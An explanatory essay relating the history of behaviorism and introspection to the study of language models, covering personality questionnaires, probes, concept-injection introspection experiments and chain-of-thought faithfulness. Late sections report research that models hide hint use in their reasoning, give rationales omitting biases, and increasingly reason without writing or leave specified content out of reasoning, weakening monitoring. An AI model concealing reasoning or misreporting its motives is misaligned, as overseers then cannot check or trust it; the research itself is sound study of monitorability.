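# The fall of behaviorism and the cognitive revolution as lessons for model psychology

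## What is model psychology, and why is it compared with behaviorism?

Model psychology is the empirical study of the traits, knowledge, dispositions and self-reports of AI models. Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), a study of how models' self-reports relate to their behavior, also uses the names "machine psychology" and "AI psychology" for the field. Researchers borrow many of their methods from human psychology, and they have inherited an old dispute about what psychologists may count as evidence.

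Behaviorism was the school that dominated American experimental psychology for much of the first half of the twentieth century. In its methodological form it admitted only publicly observable behavior as data, whatever may go on inside. From the 1950s psychologists returned to explaining behavior by internal representations and the processes that work on them, a shift that usually goes by the name of the cognitive revolution. The main dates are these:

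- **1879.** Wilhelm Wundt opens a laboratory for experimental psychology in Leipzig, the conventional starting point of the discipline.
- **1913.** John B. Watson publishes the founding manifesto of behaviorism, which rejects introspection (observers' reports of their own experience) as a source of data.
- **1957.** B. F. Skinner, the most prominent behaviorist of the time, extends his account of learning to language in *Verbal Behavior*.
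- **1959.** The linguist Noam Chomsky publishes a hostile review of Skinner's book.
- **1967.** Ulric Neisser publishes *Cognitive Psychology*, a landmark textbook of the new approach.

The dates suggest a cleaner break than there was, since behaviorist research continued and still does.

### How a language model is made

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the network on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. The result, called a base model, is good at continuing almost any kind of text but is not yet a useful assistant.

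Further training turns it into one. Developers show the network examples of good answers. They also score answers the network produces and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from human raters, another model that imitates the raters, or an automatic check such as running code. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer*, point out that human preference ratings favor fluent, confident and agreeable answers, and that nothing in this process directly supervises what happens inside the network. The process resembles the way Skinner trained pigeons with food, which is one reason behaviorism comes up in discussions of AI.

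Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. When a user types something, the network converts the text into lists of numbers and passes them through a long series of layers. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input, unlike the weights. The last layer outputs a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. A simple procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next token. Nobody writes the steps that turn the input into the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

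### A questionnaire and a probe

Psychologists often measure properties that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. They call such a property a construct and infer it from things they can observe, like answers to a questionnaire.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) applied this practice to models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They used two standard questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, for the "Big Five" personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience), and gave the items to Google's PaLM models one at a time. A prompt might begin with a short description of a person for the model to imitate, followed by a statement such as "I value cooperation over competition" and a request to rate how accurately it described the respondent, from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate").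 The researchers treated the most probable of the five possible answers as the model's choice. This is a behavioral evaluation, a test that uses only a model's inputs and outputs.

A score on such a test means little unless the test measures the trait it is meant to measure. One check is whether two tests of the same trait agree. For a base model with 62 billion weights, the average correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.05, or almost none. For a model of the same size with further training to follow instructions, it was 0.87. The further training had therefore either created whatever the questionnaires measured or made it measurable. The peer-reviewed version of the work, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, covers 18 models and reports the same pattern.

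Even when a model's answers agree across questionnaires, they may be unrelated to its behavior. In St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Serapio-García warns that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then behave aggressively in a task. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) supports this warning. When researchers assigned personas to a set of models, the Big Five answers were about as consistent as those of human respondents, but the scores correlated with behavior at only about 0.06 to 0.07. Serapio-García's team had found a closer link. When they prompted a model to be more extraverted, its social media posts changed to match. But the same kind of prompt shaped both the questionnaire answers and the posts, which could alone explain the agreement.

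Interpretability researchers instead explain a model through its internal activations and weights. (The work is called "mechanistic" when it seeks the steps of the computation.) One of their basic tools is the probe, a small classifier trained to read some property off the activations. Villuri and colleagues used probes on a very small model, with 0.6 billion weights. They gave it sets of premises, each with a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, in most cases a switch between an affirmative and a negative statement. The model answered yes every time, so its answers gave no sign that it could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. But given a valid and an invalid conclusion picked at random, a probe on the model's activations scored the valid one higher about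 96% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The model seems to have more information about validity than its answers show, but how much more is in dispute. Villuri and colleagues also looked at the output probabilities of "yes" and "no". "Yes" was always more probable, but generally by a smaller margin when the conclusion was invalid. The margin alone ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 89% of the time, and moving the cut-off between the two answers raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Most of the information that seemed hidden was already in the output probabilities.

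Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, had reported a larger gap. They tested three models with downloadable weights on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who a person's spouse is, and they did compare their probe with scores based on output probabilities. The probe was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones in all three models, with an average relative improvement of 40%. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Villuri and colleagues doubt that experiments with free-form answers can establish hidden knowledge. In their own tests of that kind, ten surface features of the answer text did at least as well as a probe.

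"Behavior" has no settled meaning here. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, equates the behavior of a basic language model with its output, and notes that some studies consider only the final output while others include the intermediate steps. The small model's behavior did distinguish valid from invalid conclusions if output probabilities count as behavior, but not if only the word it printed counts.

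Probes also detect only correlations, a limitation that Sharkey and colleagues stress. A probe can find information in the activations that the model never uses to produce its answer. To find out what the activations do, researchers use interventions, which are deliberate changes to a model's internals, and observe the effects. Suppose a model completes "the capital of France is" with "Paris". A researcher can record its activations on the same sentence about Italy, copy some of them into the run about France, and see whether the answer moves toward "Rome". If it does, those activations help determine which country's capital the model names. Other interventions delete a component or add a vector to the activations to steer the output.

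Harada and Hamada (2026) combined all these tools in *Psychological Concept Neurons*. They gave several models the 60 statements of a Big Five questionnaire and asked which trait each statement described. From the early layers onward, probes could identify the trait from the models' activations. When the researchers forced selected neurons to extreme values, the probe's prediction switched to the trait they had chosen in more than 80% of trials for some traits. The model's written answer switched to the chosen trait in about half the trials at best, and sometimes switched to another trait instead. It is evidently easier to change a probe's prediction than a model's behavior. The experiment also tested the models' ability to classify statements about personality, not whether the models have personalities themselves.

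### Same sums, different methods

Behavioral evaluations face the general problem of underdetermination, which means that the same evidence fits several different internal mechanisms. For example, two computer programs can add whole numbers in different ways. To add 47 and 38, one program works from right to left, as children do at school. It adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds the tens to get 85. The other starts at 47 and counts up by one, 38 times. Both programs give the right total for every pair of numbers, so a tester who sees only the totals can't tell them apart.

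More evidence can help distinguish the two programs, even without looking inside them. The counting program takes longer as the second number grows. The programs would also make different mistakes. A lost carry turns 85 into 75, while a miscount is more likely to give 84 or 86. The neuroscientist David Marr relied on this kind of difference in his study of human vision. He observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits, and perception experiments persuaded him that the brain does not use his first model of depth vision.

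In his 1982 book *Vision*, Marr argued that fully understanding any information-processing machine requires answers at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds, and addition is the right operation because we expect the order of the goods not to affect the total, and returning an item to cancel its price. The level of representation and algorithm concerns how the machine represents numbers and the procedure it uses to combine them. The hardware level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A child who adds from right to left may be using the same algorithm as the cash register on entirely different hardware. The two programs above, in contrast, compute the same thing with different algorithms, and they could run on the same laptop.

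*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to language models. At the computational level, researchers have the unusual advantage of knowing exactly what the training objective is, because people wrote it. Sometimes the objective alone is enough to predict odd behavior. In a letter-counting task, GPT-4, a model from 2023, was right 97% of the time when the correct count was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in text. The algorithmic level is harder to study because the network learned its representations and procedures in training, and nobody specified them. The lowest level consists of the artificial neurons and the weights that connect them. Marr thought the computational level was the most important. In his comparison, neurons alone can no more explain perception than feathers alone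 can explain how a bird flies.

### The comparison and its complication

Methodological behaviorists recorded stimuli and responses and left whatever lay between them out of the science. A researcher who gives a model prompts and scores its outputs works with the same two kinds of data. Psychologists came to think that they could not explain memory, thought or language from stimuli and responses alone. In its simplest form, the comparison with behaviorism is that model psychologists who study only prompts and outputs should expect the same difficulty.

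Watson, though, excluded inner processes on principle, whereas many model researchers can study only behavior because companies keep the weights of many leading systems private. Ku and colleagues compare this position to that of psychologists before modern neuroscience. Researchers who study model behavior also don't generally claim that behavior is all there is. *Agentic Large Language Models* presents behavioral research as a complement to mechanistic interpretability, on the grounds that such complex networks are hard to trace analytically, and *The Personality Illusion* calls for combining the two approaches.

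A more serious complication is that researchers with access to the weights can read and change a model's internals. They can record every activation, rerun an input under identical conditions, and alter one component while leaving the rest alone. Sharkey and colleagues describe this degree of access and control as "simply not possible in biological systems". The cognitive psychologists who displaced behaviorism lacked it and had to infer hidden processes from behavior, so model psychology may need a different way out of behaviorism than theirs.

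However, access does not settle every question about mechanism. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers on a clock face with 59 hours, where sums wrap around just as 8 + 6 gives 2 on an ordinary clock. They had access to every weight and concluded that the networks had learned two different algorithms. In the "Clock", the network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. In the "Pizza", it takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and works out which slice of the disc contains it.

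Later analyses put this in doubt. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents evidence that Clock and Pizza networks differ in low-level detail but carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined whole groups of neurons together, in the networks Zhong and colleagues had trained and in many new ones, and found nearly identical disc-shaped patterns in Clock and Pizza networks. They conclude that the two types share one algorithm and that the Clock, though possible in theory, does not arise naturally in practice. These networks only add two numbers, yet researchers were still revising their account of how they do it two years after the weights became public.

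## Why did psychology stop relying on introspection, and can models report on themselves?

Asking people is the most direct way to find out what goes on in their minds, and the first experimental psychologists did this in the laboratory with trained observers. The problems they ran into are a large part of why behaviorists later refused to ask at all. Language models also answer questions about themselves, and researchers now have to decide how much to trust those answers.

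### Training the observer

Psychologists knew the main objection to introspection before they had laboratories. The French philosopher Auguste Comte argued that people who attend to an experience change or destroy it. Spener's *Introspecting in the Twentieth Century* describes how Wilhelm Wundt accepted much of this objection. Wundt limited introspection to simple judgments about sensations, made under tightly controlled conditions, and studied thought and emotion by other methods.

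Some of Wundt's students, including Edward Bradford Titchener of Cornell University, dropped most of these limits. Later writers usually mean Titchener's program when they refer to introspectionism, though historians dispute how far it ever dominated psychology. Titchener thought describing experience was a skill, like chemical analysis, and wrote a 1,600-page laboratory manual to teach it.

*Titchener's Introspective Training Manual*, a chapter on these drills, describes one in detail. The student sounds two whistles together, at 1,584 and 1,980 vibrations per second, and listens for a third, lower tone. This "difference tone" has a frequency equal to the gap between the other two, here 396. On the standard account, nothing in the room vibrates at that rate, and the ear produces the tone by distorting the sound. The student repeats the exercise until sure of hearing the tone, then tries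 quieter and shorter tones, and then fainter kinds of extra tone. The instructor can play several ordinary tones and ask which is closest in pitch to the one the student claims to hear. Because acoustics predicts the answer, the instructor can easily catch a wrong report.

Titchener wrote that the average student entering the laboratory was "simply not competent" to serve as an observer in demanding experiments. Published studies normally used observers with graduate training, and Wundt reputedly rejected data from anyone who had made fewer than 10,000 laboratory introspections.

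Observers also had to unlearn the habit of attending to the object when the task was to describe the sensation. Titchener (1912) calls this the stimulus error in *The Schema of Introspection*. Someone who looks at a tilted coin and reports a round coin has made this error, because the shape in the visual experience is closer to an ellipse.

At a meeting of experimental psychologists, critics had objected that observers who saw a very brief display of letters reported things that were not there and missed much of what was. Titchener replied that the critics were making the stimulus error themselves. The observer's job was to describe the experience the display produced, and a description could be "fantastically wrong" about the letters yet accurate about the experience. This reply was consistent, but it meant that psychologists could no longer check a report in the most obvious way, by comparing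 it with the stimulus. They could still use acoustics to check reports of a difference tone, but for more complicated experiences they often had only other reports for comparison.

### The dispute over imageless thought

Oswald Külpe, another of Wundt's students, ran a laboratory in Würzburg that applied introspection to thinking. In an early experiment there, Karl Marbe asked observers to lift two weights and judge which was heavier. They did this easily, but when they described what had passed through their minds, they mentioned sensations and images and nothing that amounted to the judging. In later experiments, the Würzburg psychologists gave observers a task and questioned them about it immediately afterward. The observers reported moments of awareness, such as grasping what a question meant, that came with no picture, sound or other sensory content.

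These reports contradicted Titchener's theory that all conscious experience consists of sensory elements and that a trained observer could break any thought down into them. Observers in his laboratory reported nothing non-sensory. Titchener concluded that the Würzburg observers had either mistaken faint compounds of sensations for something else or let their theory influence their reports. Wundt also attacked the Würzburg method.

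The charge of bias could equally be made against Titchener's own observers, since each laboratory's observers reported what its theory led them to expect. Titchener said that an observer must record experience "in the terms and under the captions of psychology", and the proper terms were the elementary processes and their attributes. An observer trained to describe everything as sensations and images has no way to report a thought that is neither. The Würzburg observers had a different source of bias, because an experimenter who keeps asking questions can easily suggest the answers.

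Titchener admitted that psychologists had not settled how many mental elements there were and could not yet describe thought completely. He expected more methodical observation to make observers agree or to explain why they disagreed, but it is hard to see how it could have. If a Cornell observer and a Würzburg observer disagreed, one of them needed retraining, but the two laboratories disagreed about what good training was. Experimenters also could not produce an imageless thought on demand, as Titchener could produce a difference tone, to test which observers noticed it. By the 1920s psychologists had largely abandoned introspection as a method.

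John B. Watson had already made this a reason to abandon introspection. In his 1913 manifesto he complained that when a physicist or chemist fails to reproduce a result, colleagues look for a fault in the experimental conditions, whereas the introspective psychologist blames the observer's training. He predicted that without a change of method, psychologists would still be arguing in two hundred years about whether sounds have the quality of "extension". His remedy, removing consciousness from the science, went well beyond this complaint. The complaint also fits the study of thought and emotion much better than the study of hearing. *Titchener's Introspective Training Manual* points out that introspective methods could often readily answer the simplest questions about how sensations depend on stimuli.

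### Confident explanations and thinking aloud

Psychologists never entirely stopped asking people about their experience. The Gestalt psychologists in Germany, for example, combined descriptions of experience with checks on overt behavior. Later researchers tried to work out which kinds of report they could trust.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case for distrusting introspection in 1977. They asked shoppers to choose among identical pairs of stockings and explain their choice. Position strongly influenced which pair people picked, but the shoppers didn't mention it and denied it when the researchers suggested it. In another experiment, people rated a job applicant's flexibility. Hearing that the applicant had spilled coffee during the interview greatly influenced their ratings, but they were unaware of this. Their explanations closely matched the guesses of outside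 observers. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that people explain their own behavior much as they explain anyone else's, by applying everyday theories about what makes people act.

Nisbett and Wilson's claim was narrower than Watson's. As the encyclopedia entry *Introspection* (2010) notes, they denied only that people have access to the causes of their attitudes and behavior. They thought people could know their current sensations and the attitudes themselves with "near certainty". Even their narrower claim about causes remains contentious.

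In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out conditions under which reports are informative. They assumed that people can report what they are attending to now, or attended to recently enough to remember. Someone who multiplies two numbers in their head while thinking aloud ("seven eights are fifty-six, carry the five") is saying what the task already requires them to keep in mind. Speaking may slow them down but should leave the steps much the same. Reports made immediately after a short task can also be good. Problems begin when the experimenter asks for reasons, or for information the person never attended to, because people then infer an answer. The shoppers had no memory of being swayed by position, so they could only infer why they had chosen as they did.

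### Setting the state to be reported

Developers train language models to talk about themselves, somewhat as Titchener trained observers at Cornell to report sensations. A model may correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" only because developers trained it to say so. (A transformer is the type of network most language models use.) A model may also learn in training whether to claim or deny an inner life. A fluent, consistent self-description is therefore weak evidence that the model has detected anything about itself.

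Unlike Titchener and Külpe, an experimenter studying a model can place a known state inside it and then ask about that state. Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using a technique called concept injection. Lindsey first recorded a model's activations on a request such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for requests about other words. The resulting vector represents the concept of dust. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its network, asked whether it noticed one, and added the vector to its activations while it answered. On control trials, Lindsey added no vector.

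A second model graded the answers, counting one as a success only if it reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. The report had to come first because a model that has already written about dust could infer the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. In 100 control trials, it never claimed to detect anything. The injections also did not make it say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so a general bias toward "yes" can't explain the result.

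Most trials still failed. In one, after Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean, the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections could make the model ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. Successful answers often included details about how the injected thought "felt", which Lindsey warns may be invented, since the experiment verifies only that the model detected the injection and named the concept.

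Base models, which have had no training as assistants, often reported injections that had not happened, and none did better than chance overall. Lindsey also tested versions of Claude trained to avoid refusing requests. Some of these had high false-alarm rates, but some older ones did better than the released versions, which tended to avoid taking part in the exercise. Training evidently changes both how readily a model reports an inner state and how accurately it does so. Researchers can separate these two effects by comparing trials with and without an injection, but nobody could separate them for imageless thought.

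The experimenter has this advantage only when they know what the injected vector means. When Lindsey injected random vectors, at a higher strength, the model still reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials. It also reported injected thoughts when Lindsey reversed the sign of concept vectors. The words it gave, such as "mirror", "water" and "home", followed no discernible pattern. Nobody can say whether "mirror" was a mistake, because nobody knows what a random vector represents.

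### From the injected state to the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking the model about it. They fixed the wording of that exchange so the model could not infer the injection from the text.

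At first the model seemed unable to do the task. Its average probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and summarized Lindsey's results. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. If the document had merely encouraged the model to say yes, both numbers should have risen together. The researchers also decoded the activations at each layer as if that layer were the last. A clear "yes" signal appeared in the later layers and then faded sharply in the final two or three, so the model contained information about the injection that its answers usually left out.

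The prompt's effect was erratic, though. A poetic text raised the probability of "yes" to 47% without any injection, and injecting a concept then lowered it. The most accurate results came from meaningless filler text followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". A larger model from the Llama family fell from 75% to 38% accuracy when given the document that had helped Qwen. Injection also shifted Qwen's answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, and under several prompts it shifted them more than the answers about injection. Part of the effect may therefore be a general disturbance that shows up wherever the model is unsure. But a general disturbance wouldn't give the model information about which concept had been injected. Under the best prompt, when the researchers injected "programming", they could identify it from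 the model's late layers almost every time. They could also identify several other injected concepts, but never "cats" or "bread".

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traced how such a report comes about. The researchers gave three small models a text with ten labeled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with a label or "none", and the researchers scored only the first token of its answer. On average the models picked the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. They reported a position in 11% to 37% of trials with no injection. These rates make the models look better than they are, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. The results also depended on the labels. When the researchers used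 digits in shuffled order, one model reported an injection in 87% of trials without one.

They then looked for the responsible attention heads, which are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of all heads in each model, affected whether the model reported an injection. When the researchers reset those heads to their values from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even if later heads still carried the location. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. Redirecting the attention of those heads to a different word made that word the most common answer, though the effect was weaker in one of the models.

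Some critics describe this as generic anomaly detection. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change can count as introspection if the report depends on the change and does not simply translate it into an answer. Under either description, the interventions show that the answer depends on the injected state, and researchers can partly trace how.

### Does a model know itself better than an observer does?

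A model can answer accurately about itself without any special access to its own states. Philosophers say someone has privileged access when they can know their own states in a way that outside observers cannot. Nisbett and Wilson tested for this roughly by comparing people's reports with those of outside observers, and researchers have built stricter tests for models.

*Looking Inward* (2024) reported evidence that models can introspect. The researchers trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. Each model predicted its own answers better than a second model trained on the same facts about the first. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that the two models may differ in many ways, so a model could be better at predicting itself without introspecting.

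Song and colleagues therefore tested 21 models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference both by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences and by asking it which was better. Both methods usually picked the grammatical sentence, but they agreed only weakly after correcting for chance. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. The models apparently answered questions about grammar without drawing on the knowledge they use to produce sentences.

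A model can also seem to introspect by reading its own output. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, summarize an example from *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025). Researchers asked models to write a "factual" or a "crazy" sentence about a creature such as an elephant or a unicorn, then to say whether their temperature (a setting that controls how randomly they choose tokens) was high or low. The models generally said high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, largely regardless of the real setting. Another model that saw only the prompt and the sentence could judge the temperature just as well.

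Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can control a state that nobody could identify from the text. They told a model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and to maximize a score, without revealing that the score came from a probe on its activations. One probe measured how positively the model represented the sentence. To raise the score reliably, the model would have to change its activations while its words stayed the same. On a dataset of neutral sentences, the probe's reading drifted upward whether the researchers rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or gave random scores. Across four models and three datasets, feedback had few effects, and those were small and inconsistent. The probes were right only about 73% of the time, so the feedback was noisy, and the researchers used models without a separate reasoning stage. Even so, the result suggests a limit to Lindsey's earlier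 finding that models represent "aquariums" more strongly when told to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, because the prompt in that experiment named the target.

Concept injection remains the best evidence of privileged access, because an observer who sees only the text cannot know what the researcher injected. But models never encounter it in ordinary use. Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to ordinary self-knowledge. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's answer and asked about it. Claude said the word was an accident. When Lindsey repeated this but also injected the concept of bread into the activations that preceded the word, Claude accepted the word as intended. The model apparently drew on its earlier activations as well as the text to judge whether it had meant to write the word.

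### Written reasoning as a self-report

Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. This text can be an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* compares the evidence for this with Nisbett and Wilson's. When researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning texts. When researchers biased a model's choice and asked for an explanation, the model generally gave a plausible rationale that left out the bias.

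But a chain of thought can help solve the problem as well as explain the answer, because the model builds on its own earlier text. In Ericsson and Simon's terms, it can resemble thinking aloud when the model needs to write down intermediate results, and it is closer to the shoppers' after-the-fact explanations when the model could have reached the answer without them. We should therefore expect the text to reveal less when the model can do more without writing.

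Models can now do more without writing out their reasoning. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), models increasingly solve hard mathematics problems without writing down any working. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

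Research at OpenAI suggests the same. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over what their reasoning text contained, and presented this as good news. By November, the company's researchers expected reasoning text to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. Their *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better in initial training also reason better without writing their reasoning out. It also finds that reinforcement learning (training on scored answers) and training on text written by models can increase a model's control over its reasoning text.

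### Which self-reports to believe

The best-supported self-reports are short answers about a state the experimenter has set, from a model with a measured false-alarm rate. Claude Opus 4.1's reports of an injected thought were very probably right, because it made none on control trials. But its reports of detecting nothing were weak evidence that nothing had been injected, because it missed about four injections in five. Neither figure applies to another model, or even to another prompt. For example, a "yes" from Qwen was nearly worthless unless the prompt included the explanatory document.

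A model's explanation of why it gave an answer deserves much less trust, for the same reason as the shoppers' explanations of their stocking choices. Its statements about its grammar or temperature may be correct, but in these tests another model could have supplied the same information. Written reasoning is useful evidence for tasks that a model can't do without it, but there are fewer of those tasks than there were a year ago. Some of Claude's answers also described emotional reactions to the injected concepts. Lindsey had injected only the concepts, and had no independent way to check whether anything in the model corresponded to the emotions.

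## What did behaviorists claim, and which of their claims appear in AI research?

Watson wanted to end the disputes over introspection by changing what psychologists counted as data. Later behaviorists kept his label but defended other claims, so a critic who calls AI research "behaviorist" could mean several things. Watson's methodological behaviorism is a rule about what psychologists should study. Skinner's radical behaviorism is mainly a theory of what causes behavior. Logical behaviorism, which philosophers developed, is a theory of what mental words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* treats the three as logically distinct but finds elements of each in Skinner's work.

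### Watson's rule about data

In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, Watson (1913) admitted that his position owed much to nearly twelve years of experiments on animals. Other psychologists valued such work only for what it suggested about consciousness. One distinguished colleague remarked, "And they call this psychology!" while looking over Watson's apparatus for testing animals' color vision. A researcher who had found out how quickly a rat learned and which signals it responded to still had to guess what the rat experienced before these psychologists would count the results as psychology.

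In his main example, which used that kind of apparatus, an experimenter shows an animal two lights, each of a single wavelength, and gives it food at one and punishment at the other. The animal soon learns to go to the light with the food. A traditional psychologist would ask whether the animal sees two colors or two shades of gray. Watson asked whether it was responding to the difference in wavelength or in intensity. The experimenter can settle that by varying the brightness and watching what the animal does. Watson would have treated a hungry rat the same way, recording how long it had gone without food and how often it pressed a lever for more, but not how hunger felt.

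Watson was willing to listen to his human subjects. He would ask a person to adjust one light until it matched another, and he called this an "abridged behavior method" because it saved the time needed to train the person with rewards and punishments. If he distrusted the answer, he could go back to the longer method. Someone with defective color vision might insist that two reds are identical, but if they can learn to avoid the one that brings punishment, the two must differ for them in some way. The small language model that answered yes to every logic problem resembles this subject, because its output probabilities showed a difference that its answers did not.

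The strongest objection to Watson is that psychologists can limit their data to behavior without limiting their theories to it. Physicists record meter readings and propose theories about electrons. A psychologist can likewise record only lever presses and conclude that the rat remembers where the food was. Watson wanted to exclude such conclusions as well, and proposed a psychology that would never use words like "mind" or "imagery". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Stephen Stich's complaint that an enormous body of experimental results makes no sense unless organisms process information in their heads. A cognitive psychologist can obey a rule that covers only data, but extending the rule to theories excludes the best explanations of the data.

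Watson's reasons also give less support to testing only a model's outputs than one might expect. He distrusted introspection because other observers could not check it. But any researcher with a model's weights can run the same input and record the same activations, so others can check activations just as they can check a lever press. Watson also suspected that thinking consisted of tiny movements of the speech muscles, and he said the only obstacle to measuring them was practical.

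### Skinner on inner causes

Skinner thought this rule conceded too much to believers in a nonphysical mind. In a 1945 paper, excerpted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, he wrote that methodological behaviorism "was never good behaviorism". In his view, methodological behaviorists divided the world into public and private events and studied only the public ones, which left "experience" to their opponents. Skinner argued that a private event can be physical. In a remark the Foundation also reproduces, he said his toothache was "just as physical as my typewriter", though not public. Other people can teach a child the word "toothache" because they infer the pain from groans, facial expressions and a hand held to the jaw.

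Skinner denied that feelings cause behavior. In *About Behaviorism* (1974), he described a child who refuses a nutritious but unappetizing food, then eventually eats it when no other food is available. We naturally say that going without food made the child hungry and that hunger made the child eat. Skinner agreed that the child feels hungry, but he regarded the feeling as a by-product of the same history that leads to the eating. His motive was partly practical. He thought that explaining a remark with something like "because I felt angry" satisfies our curiosity too early, so that nobody asks what in the person's surroundings produced both the anger and the remark.

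He had set out the argument more fully in a 1953 chapter, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation republished as *Why Organisms Behave* (2014). Suppose an animal has had no water for a day, becomes thirsty, and drinks. If our only evidence of thirst is that the animal drinks, thirst can't explain the drinking. If we infer thirst from the lack of water, we still need to know the animal's history. And if deprivation reliably produces thirst, and thirst reliably produces drinking, we can predict the drinking from the deprivation and skip the middle step. Thirst was no use for controlling behavior either, because nobody could set it directly. They had to withhold water or feed the animal salt.

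Much of this argument depended on what scientists could do in 1953. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's text, Skinner concedes that independent information about thirst would be better than information about the past, because thirst is a present condition, and that a way to alter thirst directly would increase our control of behavior. Researchers with access to a model's weights have both, since they can read its activations and change them without retraining it, as in the concept injection experiments. Skinner also argued that we would still have to ask where the inner state came from, which seems right. A developer who finds a vector that makes a model flatter its users can subtract it, but will also want to know which part of the training produced it.

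The more basic objection is that an individual's history affects behavior through how the individual represents the situation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who has often been rewarded for pointing at ice cream won't point at it if they don't recognize it as ice cream. Language models raise the same problem. Suppose raters reward true answers, but the true answer to every question they ask is also the popular one. A model that has learned to give true answers and a model that has learned to give popular ones will earn the same rewards. They will differ on the first question about a common misconception, and we couldn't predict from their past rewards which model will get it right.

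Skinner could answer that a complete history, including the order of the training examples and the network's starting weights, does determine the result. This is true in principle for a computer program. But the only general way to predict the model's behavior from that history is to repeat the whole training and test the resulting model.

Two other claims are often associated with Skinner's view: that organisms have no innate principles to guide their learning, and that all learning is a single general-purpose process. Gallistel (1998) lists both as assumptions in *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific*. Someone could reject both and still agree with Skinner that feelings are by-products. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* adds that Skinner extended the behaviorist ban to inner physiology, which is too strong for his later work. In his 1974 book, Skinner expected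 physiologists to explain eventually how an organism's past changes it, and thought psychologists could continue their own work in the meantime.

### Pain as a way of behaving

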